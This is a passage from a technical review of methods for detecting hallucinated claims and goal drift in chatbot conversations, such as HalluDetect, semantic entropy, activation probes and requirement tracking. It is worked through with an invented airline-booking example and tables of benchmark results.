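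*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal representations instead, so the method rarely suits a company that rents its model. It measures how strongly the retrieved documents influence each token, on the theory that supported tokens depend on the documents more than invented ones do. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) points out that span-level detectors such as LettuceDetect don't return the matching evidence, so a reviewer has to search the fare rules to find out whether a highlight is right.

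### HalluDetect: checking a legal chatbot turn by turn

Most of these tests use isolated claims. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, built a checker for whole conversations with a chatbot that advises consumers in India on their legal rights. For each turn, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, to reduce false flags caused by a missed passage.
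2. A language model summarises the earlier conversation, with most of the detail coming from the user's messages.
3. The model compares the reply with the documents and the summary, and lists each suspect sentence with a reason.
4. A second prompt removes mistaken entries and rates the others from 1 to 5 for severity. The checker discards everything below 4.

A final prompt merges the results for all turns and removes duplicates. In one example, the first pass flagged two phone numbers and the sentence "Feel free to ask...". The phone numbers were missing from the documents and received a score of 5. The polite offer received a score of 1 and was removed.

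The test set contains 115 conversations between legal experts and the chatbot, averaging about seven turns each. Human annotators marked each flag as right or wrong and listed problems the detector had missed.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
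| HHEM 2.1, an entailment-based detector | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. HalluDetect's advantage comes almost entirely from precision, because the other two detectors flagged polite phrases, questions and common-sense advice. Nearly half of HalluDetect's flags were still wrong.

Anaokar and colleagues report only these scores as a measure of agreement with the annotators, and give no statistic that corrects for chance agreement. They also describe the labelling inconsistently. In one passage, the annotators use HalluDetect itself to flag problems, while in an appendix, legal experts annotate the conversations. If the annotators started from HalluDetect's flags, they may have overlooked problems it missed, and its true recall would then be lower than the table suggests.

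The HalluDetect paper's conclusion recommends the checker for real-time use, but its efficiency analysis describes offline or delayed checking, which is more realistic. The checker processes about 69,000 tokens per conversation, 2.5 times as many as the chatbot. The estimated running time of 23 minutes per conversation is probably far too high, since it assumes that the model processes input as slowly as it generates output.

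### What conversation history adds to the check

Lewis and colleagues found that VISTA, which checks each turn's claims against trusted sources and the dialogue, detected contradictions substantially better when the dialogue was included. Anaokar and colleagues didn't run HalluDetect without the conversation history, so their scores don't measure how much the history helps. Some facts appear only in the conversation. HalluDetect wrongly flagged an email address in a draft letter because the address wasn't in the legal documents, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat.

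Checking claims against the conversation history can also miss errors. HalluDetect instructs its model to assume that the history never contains inconsistencies. In the invented conversation, the assistant could therefore repeat in turn 3 that the fare includes a checked bag and pass the check, because its own unsupported sentence from turn 2 would count as evidence. HalluDetect's summary leaves out most of what the chatbot wrote, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The risk matters in practice because *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that ungrounded claims become a worse problem over several turns as early errors carry forward.

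A safer rule is to treat the user's messages differently from the assistant's. The user's messages can support claims about the user's own details and wishes, such as an email address or a preferred day. The assistant's earlier replies can help resolve a pronoun, but they shouldn't count as evidence for a claim. If the monitor flagged a claim in turn 2, it should flag it again when the assistant repeats it in turn 3.

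### From claims to a turn score

One of the three claims in the invented turn 2 is unsupported, so the share of unsupported claims is 1/3, or 33%, and the score for "any claim unsupported" is 1. If the assistant had added 17 correct details about the flight, the second score would still be 1, but the share would have dropped to 1/20, or 5%, even though the traveller would be no better off.

"Any claim unsupported" is therefore the better score for deciding what to do about a particular reply, but its false flags accumulate with each claim checked. Decision model A in the 2,992-claim test wrongly rejected 10.5% of supported claims. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 28% for a reply with three supported claims (1 − 0.895³) and 89% for a reply with 20. Real traffic may be easier than the benchmark, but long replies will still get more false flags.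 Counting only severe claims, as HalluDetect does, is a reasonable compromise.

The share suits comparisons over many turns, such as one week with the next or an old model with a new one. It depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. "A seat is free on the 10:15 flight on Saturday" could become three claims: that a Saturday flight exists, that it leaves at 10:15 and that it has a free seat. The invented turn would then score 1/5 instead of 1/3, even though the reply is the same. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural endpoint and that earlier research found no consistent benefit from finer claims. The splitter should therefore stay fixed while scores are compared, and old scores should be recomputed when it changes. A turn with no verifiable claims should have a blank score, because a zero would make the average look better than it is.

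### Supported, but not necessarily true

Suppose the airline raised its change fee to 40 euros last week and the assistant still has the old fare rules. The claim about a 30-euro fee passes, and a better checker will pass it more reliably, because the check assumes the source is correct. This assumption is explicit in HalluDetect's prompt, which describes the retrieved text as "the absolute truth". The claim and the passage match in the trace, so the only clue is the document's date or version, if the application stored it. Once somebody finds the outdated page, they can use the stored passages to list every reply that relied on it.

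A retrieval failure has the opposite effect. The monitor reports a claim as unsupported even though a supporting passage may exist. The trace lists the passages the assistant received, and the monitor can search the complete fare rules again. If the right passage was already in the context window, the monitor failed to match it to the claim. Otherwise, the assistant's search failed, and the reply was right only by luck or from the model's training. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching this earlier, with a small classifier that decides whether the retrieved text can answer the question before the assistant writes anything. The paper reports accuracy comparable to GPT-4o's, with delays shorter by orders of magnitude. A trace is worth reviewing if the classifier marks the text as insufficient and the assistant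 still replies confidently.

Omissions pass every check described so far. Suppose the fare rules also require the traveller to pay any difference in fare, and the assistant mentions only the 30-euro fee. The sentence is correct and the passage supports it, but the traveller still gets an unexpected bill. HalluDetect's prompts deliberately exclude such cases if the partial information is accurate. The missing condition is in the trace, in a retrieved passage that the reply never used. To find it, the monitor has to list the conditions in the passages that affect the price or the traveller's choice, then check whether the reply includes them. The benchmark scores above don't measure how well a monitor does this.

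A true statement from general knowledge can fail the check. If the assistant mentions that Lisbon is an hour behind Madrid, the claim counts as unsupported under the LLM-AggreFact convention because the fare rules don't include it. HalluDetect exempts general knowledge but still checks specific details such as phone numbers and addresses. Even so, it missed a plausible but wrong address for an Air India office.

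The trace shows the same results for the remark about Lisbon and the one about the checked bag: an unsupported verdict, no relevant passage after a wider search, and no contradiction. The travel company can require a source for claims about prices, baggage, dates and refunds, where a wrong answer costs money. For other claims, it needs evidence from outside the documents, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

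## Estimating unsupported claims when there is no source text

The fare rules in the invented conversation neither confirm nor contradict the assistant's sentence about the checked bag. Many other claims come from the model's training alone, with no document to check them against. A monitor can instead look for signs that the model had little basis for what it wrote: low probabilities for the chosen words, different answers when the software repeats the question, or certain patterns in the model's internal activations. Each of these gives an estimate of the chance that a claim is false, but none can establish whether the fare includes a bag.

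### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of them. The perplexity of a token is the inverse of the probability p that the model gave it:

perplexity = 1 / p.

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the software didn't pick:

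entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that after the words "Its fare" in the invented turn 2, the model gives "includes" a probability of 0.5, "covers" 0.3 and "excludes" 0.2. The perplexity of "includes" is 2, and the entropy is 1.03 nats. But "includes" and "covers" mean the same thing here. If the model had put their combined 0.8 on "includes", the entropy would have been only 0.50 nats, even though the doubt about whether the fare includes the bag would be the same. So about half of the 1.03 nats comes from doubt about wording.

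In a long reply, one doubtful detail hardly changes the overall perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), because the formula averages over all N tokens. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a perplexity of 1.11. If one of them drops to 0.1, the perplexity rises only to 1.24, although that token's own perplexity is 10. A monitor should therefore use the highest token perplexity within a name, date or number.

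These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on short trivia answers, 0.74 on long factual answers and 0.67 on long medical ones. The trivia test was also easier because it kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. Chat replies often resemble the long answers more than the trivia.

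### Disagreement between repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to remove the doubt about wording. Their method has three steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one logically implies the other.
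3. The software computes the entropy over the groups instead of over the words.

The result is called semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, p(c) is just the share of answers in that group, so the monitor needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well as one that uses token probabilities.

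In the invented conversation, a monitor could ask the model ten times how many checked bags the fare includes. Suppose the model answers "one" six times, "none" three times and "two" once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all ten have different meanings. If the model answers "one" all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, even if the fare includes no checked bags.

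Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of a question set and an open model, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers. In one case, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful. The travel company could get the same kind of false flag if the method separated "a checked bag" from "a 23-kilo checked bag".

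A chat reply usually makes several claims, and regenerating the whole reply does little to check them because the new version may mention different things. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then collected three new answers to each question. This takes a lot of computation for one turn. With two questions per claim, a reply with three claims would need 18 extra answers, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers' meanings.

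It may not be worthwhile. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same replies for every detector. The table shows some of its question-answering results, with the lowest and highest AUC across two Llama and two Qwen models.

| Detector | What it reads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | Text of the reply | 0.62–0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers | Text of several replies | 0.63–0.74 |
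| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | Several replies and their probabilities | 0.59–0.66 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | Activations | 0.74–0.81 |
| ICR Probe | Activations | 0.58–0.61 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models with a fraction of the computation. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten, which may have lowered semantic entropy's scores, and the labels came from GPT-4o mini. Even so, a builder who can get token probabilities should try perplexity first. The last row shows that access to activations does not necessarily make a detector better.

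### Confident errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random choices made during sampling. They say the method doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, which is slightly worse than chance. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since answers that all agree have almost no entropy. But the other detectors also did worse on the repeated errors, with token probability falling from 0.82 to 0.63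 and a probe from 0.92 to 0.79.

Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues in frontier models, disagreement will reveal a shrinking share of errors.

Common misconceptions are one source of repeated errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

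Reasoning seems to make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model agreed rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten comparisons of this kind. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, so a company shouldn't turn it off to help the monitor, but it should recheck the monitor after any change of mode. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on, so a monitor that kept its old settings after the change would have ranked the answers backwards.

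Althoubi also cites work by Ding in which GPT-4.1, a commercial model, was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The data came from runs by participants in a graduate course, with no record of the exact model version, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Asking a different model is a promising way to catch errors that one model repeats consistently. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer every time. The travel company could send the question about the bag to a second provider's model and check the answer if the two disagree. Two models with similar training data will still share some mistakes.

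### Probes that read activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score each token as the model writes it:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b).

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, taken about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The probe multiplies each number in hᵢ by a learned weight from w, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 1.4 gives a score of 0.80, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. This takes so little computation that the score is ready almost as soon as the token.

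The probes are meant to detect invented entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. An entity often consists of several tokens, and its score is the highest score among them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. If the four tokens scored 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the phrase would get 0.85, whereas an average would give 0.28 and hide the error.

Training a probe requires many examples of true and invented entities. Obeso and colleagues had five open models (two versions of Llama, and one each of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) write long answers on topics that included biographies, court cases and research literature. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. The last two labels counted as hallucinated, and each token in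 an entity got that entity's label. With some short trivia answers added, the training set had about 25,000 samples.

The labels contain many errors. To measure them, Obeso and colleagues rewrote passages from Wikipedia, planted 904 false details and ran the same labelling process. The process found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A human annotator who checked 50 of the ordinary labels agreed with 84% of them. Real errors are probably harder to find than the planted ones, because Wikipedia facts are easy to look up.

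These labeling errors affect the test results as well as the training, because the long test answers were labeled the same way. If the search missed a false claim, a probe that correctly flags it is marked wrong. A probe could also get credit for wrongly flagging true but obscure details that the search couldn't confirm.

### How well the probes worked

The main results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the five models. Recall is measured at the threshold that flags 10% of correct entities.

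| Method | Long factual answers: AUC | Long factual answers: recall | Medical answers: AUC | Short trivia answers: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' lead is largest on long answers. Their training data included no medical answers from that test set, which suggests they learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. Training only on short trivia answers takes fewer resources, but it lowered the AUC on long answers by about 0.10.

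Adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They improve detection, but they can also change what the model writes. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4% when there was no limit on these changes. Obeso and colleagues fixed this by penalising departures from the original model's token probabilities during training. The knowledge score was then 71.2%, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe. A linear probe doesn't change the model's replies, so it is simpler for a first trial.

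On long answers, the best probes found about 70% of invented entities at a false-positive rate of 10%. If 1% of entities were invented, only 6.6% of the flagged entities would be invented, the same precision as in the 10,000-turn example. Longer replies would also get more false flags, as they do in a grounding check.

### Declining to answer on a high score

Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop replies during generation, on a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Whenever a token scored above 0.5, the software halted the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". For every 1,000 questions put to Llama 3.3 70B, their percentages work out as follows:

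| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the correct ones. Accuracy on the questions that still got an answer rose from 28% to 50%. Obeso and colleagues conclude that practical reliability "remains insufficient for production deployment", and they call the trade-off impractical where users expect help as well as accuracy.

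That verdict seems right if the score is used to block replies. When a score is high, the travel assistant could instead look up the detail before answering, or the chat window could mark it as unconfirmed. A false flag would then cause a short delay or an unnecessary warning, but the traveller would still get an answer.

### Later probe tests

Two later papers report better scores, but neither removes the main difficulties. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network and used the labelled data that Obeso and colleagues released. On long answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%, so a company using that threshold would see little improvement.

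The figures may also be unreliable. The accuracy column repeats the AUC column digit for digit, although these are different measures. Perplexity and entropy score at or below chance on every dataset, contrary to Obeso and colleagues' results.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trains them together with the probe, which gives a single score for the whole answer. For Qwen3 32B, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.87 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.84 on medical questions. The method also worked when the probe scored the answer before the model had written it. The travel assistant could use such a score to decide when to search for documents.

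Mrykhin and Malykh then trained a probe on two datasets and tested it on a third:

| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe | With added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Medical questions | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| School mathematics | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Most of these results are close to the 0.5 that random scores would give. The answers in the three datasets differ greatly in form, which probably explains much of the poor transfer. Obeso and colleagues saw better transfer after training on long answers about many subjects. Neither result covers baggage rules or airport transfers, so the travel company would need labelled examples from its own conversations before it could trust a probe's threshold.

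All three papers on training probes used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The probes' scores are weak evidence about current frontier models, which make different errors and usually reason before they answer. A developer with access to a frontier model would have to repeat the tests on it.

### Who can use each method

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use everything described so far. A customer of a closed model can't attach a probe to the model that writes the replies, so its options depend on what the provider returns with each reply:

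| Method | Access required | Extra work per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each chosen token | Almost none |
| Entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives too | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy, counting answers | Text only | Several more answers per question, plus comparisons |
| Linear probe | Activations | Almost none |
| Probe with adapters | Activations, and permission to modify the model | Little |
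| Web search | Text only | Several searches and model calls per claim |

Asking a model to check its own reply also requires only text. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from a model's reply back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. Training the models for this task improved the results only slightly.

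A customer without access to a closed model's internals may be able to run an open model beside it, feed the open model the finished reply and attach the probe there. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, a probe's AUC on another model's answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. Mrykhin and Malykh also found that probes work across models, and that a larger detector usually does better. Small models have more trouble judging a large model's answers, perhaps because they never learned some of the facts. The method is therefore likely to work least well on answers from the most capable closed models.

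*Grounding Probes* (2026) develops the same idea and includes answers from two closed models, but it tests only whether a reply agrees with a supplied source text. Its results therefore provide little evidence about claims made from memory. Each probe works with only one observer model, so a company that changes the observer has to extract the hidden states again and refit the probe. The extraction takes less than an hour on one data-centre graphics processor.

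### Wrong relations and recent changes

Many false statements contain no invented entity. Obeso and colleagues give the example of a sentence that names a real senator and a real treaty-making body but may misstate their connection to events. The labelling process sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes were trained on some wrong relations, but they weren't designed to find them. The sentence about the bag in the invented turn 2 could be wrong in the same way. The fare and checked bags both exist, so the only possible error is in the word "includes".

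Errors caused by changes in the world are even harder to detect. Suppose the airline included a checked bag until last month, and the model's training data ended a year ago. The model could give "includes" a very high probability and repeat the claim ten times out of ten. A probe probably wouldn't flag the claim either, because it was true in the training data. Only information from outside the model can reveal this error.

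### Checking claims on the web

When there is no source text to check a reply against, search-based fact checking can look for evidence elsewhere. Systems such as SAFE and FActScore split the reply into claims, much as a grounding check does, then search for evidence on each claim and ask a language model whether the evidence supports it. One sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls, so Obeso and colleagues consider these systems too slow and expensive to run during generation.

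Their own labelling process took about 45 seconds and $0.70 for each text of one to two thousand tokens. At that rate, checking 10,000 replies would cost $7,000. Chat replies are usually shorter and should cost less, but checking them this way is still far more expensive than a grounding check. A company could search only when a cheaper signal raises a flag. Checking the 1,060 flagged turns in the 10,000-turn example would cost $742, but would leave out the 30 bad turns that the first monitor missed.

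A check that takes 45 seconds is too slow to run before most chat replies are sent. Running it afterwards is acceptable if the user hasn't yet acted on the claim.

The test with planted errors showed that slow checking can be inaccurate. Some of its false flags probably arose because the process labels a claim a hallucination when it finds no evidence for it. A monitor should correct the user only when the search finds contradicting evidence.

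A search query needs as much context as an extracted claim does. A query about the bag should include the traveller's fare type and travel date, because the airline's current baggage page may have different rules for each fare.

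## Measuring drift from the user's goal

Drift scores are meant to catch errors that checks on claims miss. For example, if the confirmation in the invented turn 4 correctly gives the day as Saturday, it will pass every check on its claims, even though the traveller asked for Sunday.

A drift score can rise for three reasons. The topic may have changed, for example because the traveller stopped to ask about the weather. The user may have changed the goal, as the traveller did by asking for Sunday instead of Saturday. Or the assistant may have departed from a goal the user still has. Only the third is a fault, and the term "goal drift" is best kept for it. Several published measures rise in all three cases.

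### Distance from the first request

The cheapest measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The monitor embeds the user's first request and each of the assistant's later replies or actions, and computes

distance = 1 − cos(a, b), where cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| × |b|).

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The distance is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 1 for lists at right angles.

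Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the traveller's first request has the embedding (1, 0). Every embedding in this invented table is a vector of length 1, so its cosine with the first request equals its first number.

| Turn | What the assistant did | Embedding | Distance from first request | What the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave the fee for moving to Saturday | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | Yes |
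| 2 | Offered a Saturday flight | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | Yes |
| 3 | Listed two Sunday flights | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | Yes |
| 4 | Booked the Saturday flight | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | No |

With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor flags turn 3, where the assistant did what the traveller asked, but not turn 4, where it made the wrong booking. Turn 4 scores lower because the assistant booked the Saturday from the first request. Measuring the distance from the latest message wouldn't help either, since "book the cheaper one" doesn't mention a day. Any combined score that includes this distance will have the same problem. The distance is more useful for finding conversations that have changed subject.

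*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to different texts. In its benchmark, a language model plays the user and records its actual intention at every turn. The tested model describes what it thinks the user wants, and the drift score is the average distance between the two descriptions. This score comes closer to measuring goal drift, but it requires a record of the user's true intention, which a live monitor doesn't have.

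The drift score was a poor guide to whether users reached their goals. On one of the two sets of simulated users, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest drift of 17 models (0.149) and completed the user's goal in 78% of conversations, while Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest drift (0.672) and completed 89%. A language model judged completion, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### A judge that has the goal

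An LLM judge can read the goal, the conversation and the new reply, and grade how well the reply serves the goal. If grades run from 1 (not aligned) to 5 (perfectly aligned), a drift score between 0 and 1 is

drift = (5 − grade) / 4.

A grade of 2, for example, gives a drift of 0.75. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used a judge with this five-point scale. The judge graded each reply on whether it fitted the profile of the person the model was playing, advanced the stated goal and suited the conversation.

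The goal given to the judge matters more than the grading scale. A judge that received only the traveller's first request would probably give the Saturday booking in turn 4 a high grade and mark down a correct Sunday booking. The judge needs the current goal, so a person or a program has to keep it up to date.

Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues (2025), in *GAF-Guard*, a monitoring framework from IBM, use "drift" in a narrower sense. Their drift monitor checks the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies, and tests whether each message belongs to the purpose for which the company deployed the assistant. They wrote synthetic prompts, some about software development and some about other subjects, and compared several methods:

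- A judge with written grading steps had an accuracy of 86%.
- A model that first saw examples generated for the particular use case had an accuracy of 83%.
- A model that saw fixed, general examples had an accuracy of 66%.
- A model that received a direct question and no examples labelled every prompt as relevant.

These figures come from artificial prompts in a single field, so they are weak evidence about real traffic. The last result is still a useful warning, because many builders would start by asking a model a plain yes-or-no question.

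The most accurate method also averages each score with earlier ones, so a single off-topic message could go unnoticed. On its scale of 0 to 10, three messages that score 9 and one that scores 1 average 7, which is still in the range for "definitely in context". All four messages in the invented conversation are about a flight, so this monitor would correctly treat them as on topic, and the wrong booking would go through without a flag.

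### Divergence from a reference model

Dongre and colleagues' main measure compares the tested model with a reference model that has the user's goal in its prompt. Both models read the same conversation, and each gives a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)),

where q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, p(y) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two models agree completely.

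Suppose the assistant gives Saturday a probability of 0.7 and Sunday 0.3 when it fills in the date in the invented turn 4, while the reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then D = 0.7 ln 7 + 0.3 ln(1/3) = 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03 nats. If both models gave Sunday 0.9, D would be zero.

The measure can detect a single decisive word that hardly changes an embedding. But it also rises when the models merely word things differently, and it needs token probabilities from both models, which many companies can't get. Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the reference and caution that it isn't ground truth. They gave it the original goal along with the conversation, so in the travel example it might still choose Saturday after the traveller had switched to Sunday.

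### A list of current requirements

The remaining approach records what the user wants and updates the record whenever the user changes it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat the user's goal as a set G of separate requirements, with three ways to change it:

- Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}
- Replace(g, h): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {h}

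The symbol ∪ adds an item to the set and \ removes one. Applied to the invented conversation, the rules give this:

| Turn | Change to the list | Current requirements | What the assistant did | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add Saturday, limit of 50 euros, aisle seat | Saturday; at most 50 euros; aisle seat | Gave the change fee | None |
| 2 | Replace 50 with 80 euros; delete aisle seat | Saturday; at most 80 euros | Offered a Saturday flight | None |
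| 3 | Replace Saturday with Sunday | Sunday; at most 80 euros | Listed two Sunday flights | None |
| 4 | Add the cheaper of the two listed flights | Sunday; at most 80 euros; cheaper listed flight | Booked the Saturday flight | Day and flight |

The simplest drift score is the number of current requirements that a reply or action violates. For a booking, one violation should be enough to raise a flag. The booking request contains a date, so ordinary software can check it against the list of requirements before the application carries out the request. Checking a free-text reply usually takes an LLM judge.

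The monitor should keep deleted and replaced requirements in a separate list. Saturday was a requirement until turn 3, so the monitor can report from this list that the assistant acted on a stale requirement, meaning one the user has since changed or withdrawn. A booking for Tuesday would suggest a different cause, since the traveller never mentioned Tuesday.

Each item also needs a field name. Zhang and colleagues found that in tasks with tool calls, models often put a replacement value in the wrong field. When booking travel, for example, a model might wrongly enter Sunday as the date of the return flight. A monitor that only looked for the word "Sunday" in the booking request would miss this error.

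When the user changes a requirement, any conclusions based on it need to be checked again. The assistant looked up the 30-euro fee for a change to Saturday, so once the traveller asks for Sunday, the tracker (the model that maintains the list) should mark the fee as unconfirmed.

Keeping the list correct is harder for some changes than for others. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe an intention as a task f together with a set of details C, and distinguish three changes:

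- In a reveal, f and C stay the same, but the user discloses another detail from C.
- In a revision, f stays the same and the user changes the value of a disclosed detail.
- In a switch, f itself changes, and any details the two tasks share carry over.

Researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current intention after each turn of conversations about school mathematics, and a separate judge compared its answer with the true one. GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time with one revision and 96% with two, but only 89% with one switch and 82% with two. Turn 4 of the invented conversation contains a switch, from finding flights to booking one, and the tracker has to carry over Sunday. Switches like this are especially important to test because they often involve a payment.

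### How much changed requirements hurt

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure the damage from changed requirements. They took automatically graded tasks, split each into separate requirements and added two kinds of misleading material, called variants and decoys. A variant is a plausible value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A decoy is a plausible condition that the user later withdraws. They kept a decoy only if following it would change the grader's result.

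A language model plays the user, introducing these changes over many turns and then asking for the final answer without repeating the requirements. In a calibration run on 627 tasks, conversations averaged 13 turns at the lightest level of revision and 37 at the heaviest. The main test has 125 tasks, and the table shows the share of those tasks on which each model got full credit.

| Model | Whole task at once | Light revision | Medium revision | Heavy revision |
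|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| HY3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The rates in the first column look low because 42 of the 125 tasks ask for a summary or a description of a table, where full credit is nearly impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full credit on those. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks when it received the whole task at once, and 33 after heavy revision.

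Because length alone can lower accuracy, Zhang and colleagues ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B in which the user gave the final requirements in the first message and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as those in which the user revised the requirements, and a similar amount of user text. The mean score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single turn and 0.469 with revisions.

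Length therefore explains little of the average loss. School mathematics was an exception, where the control and revised conversations both scored 0.667, compared with 0.952 for a single turn.

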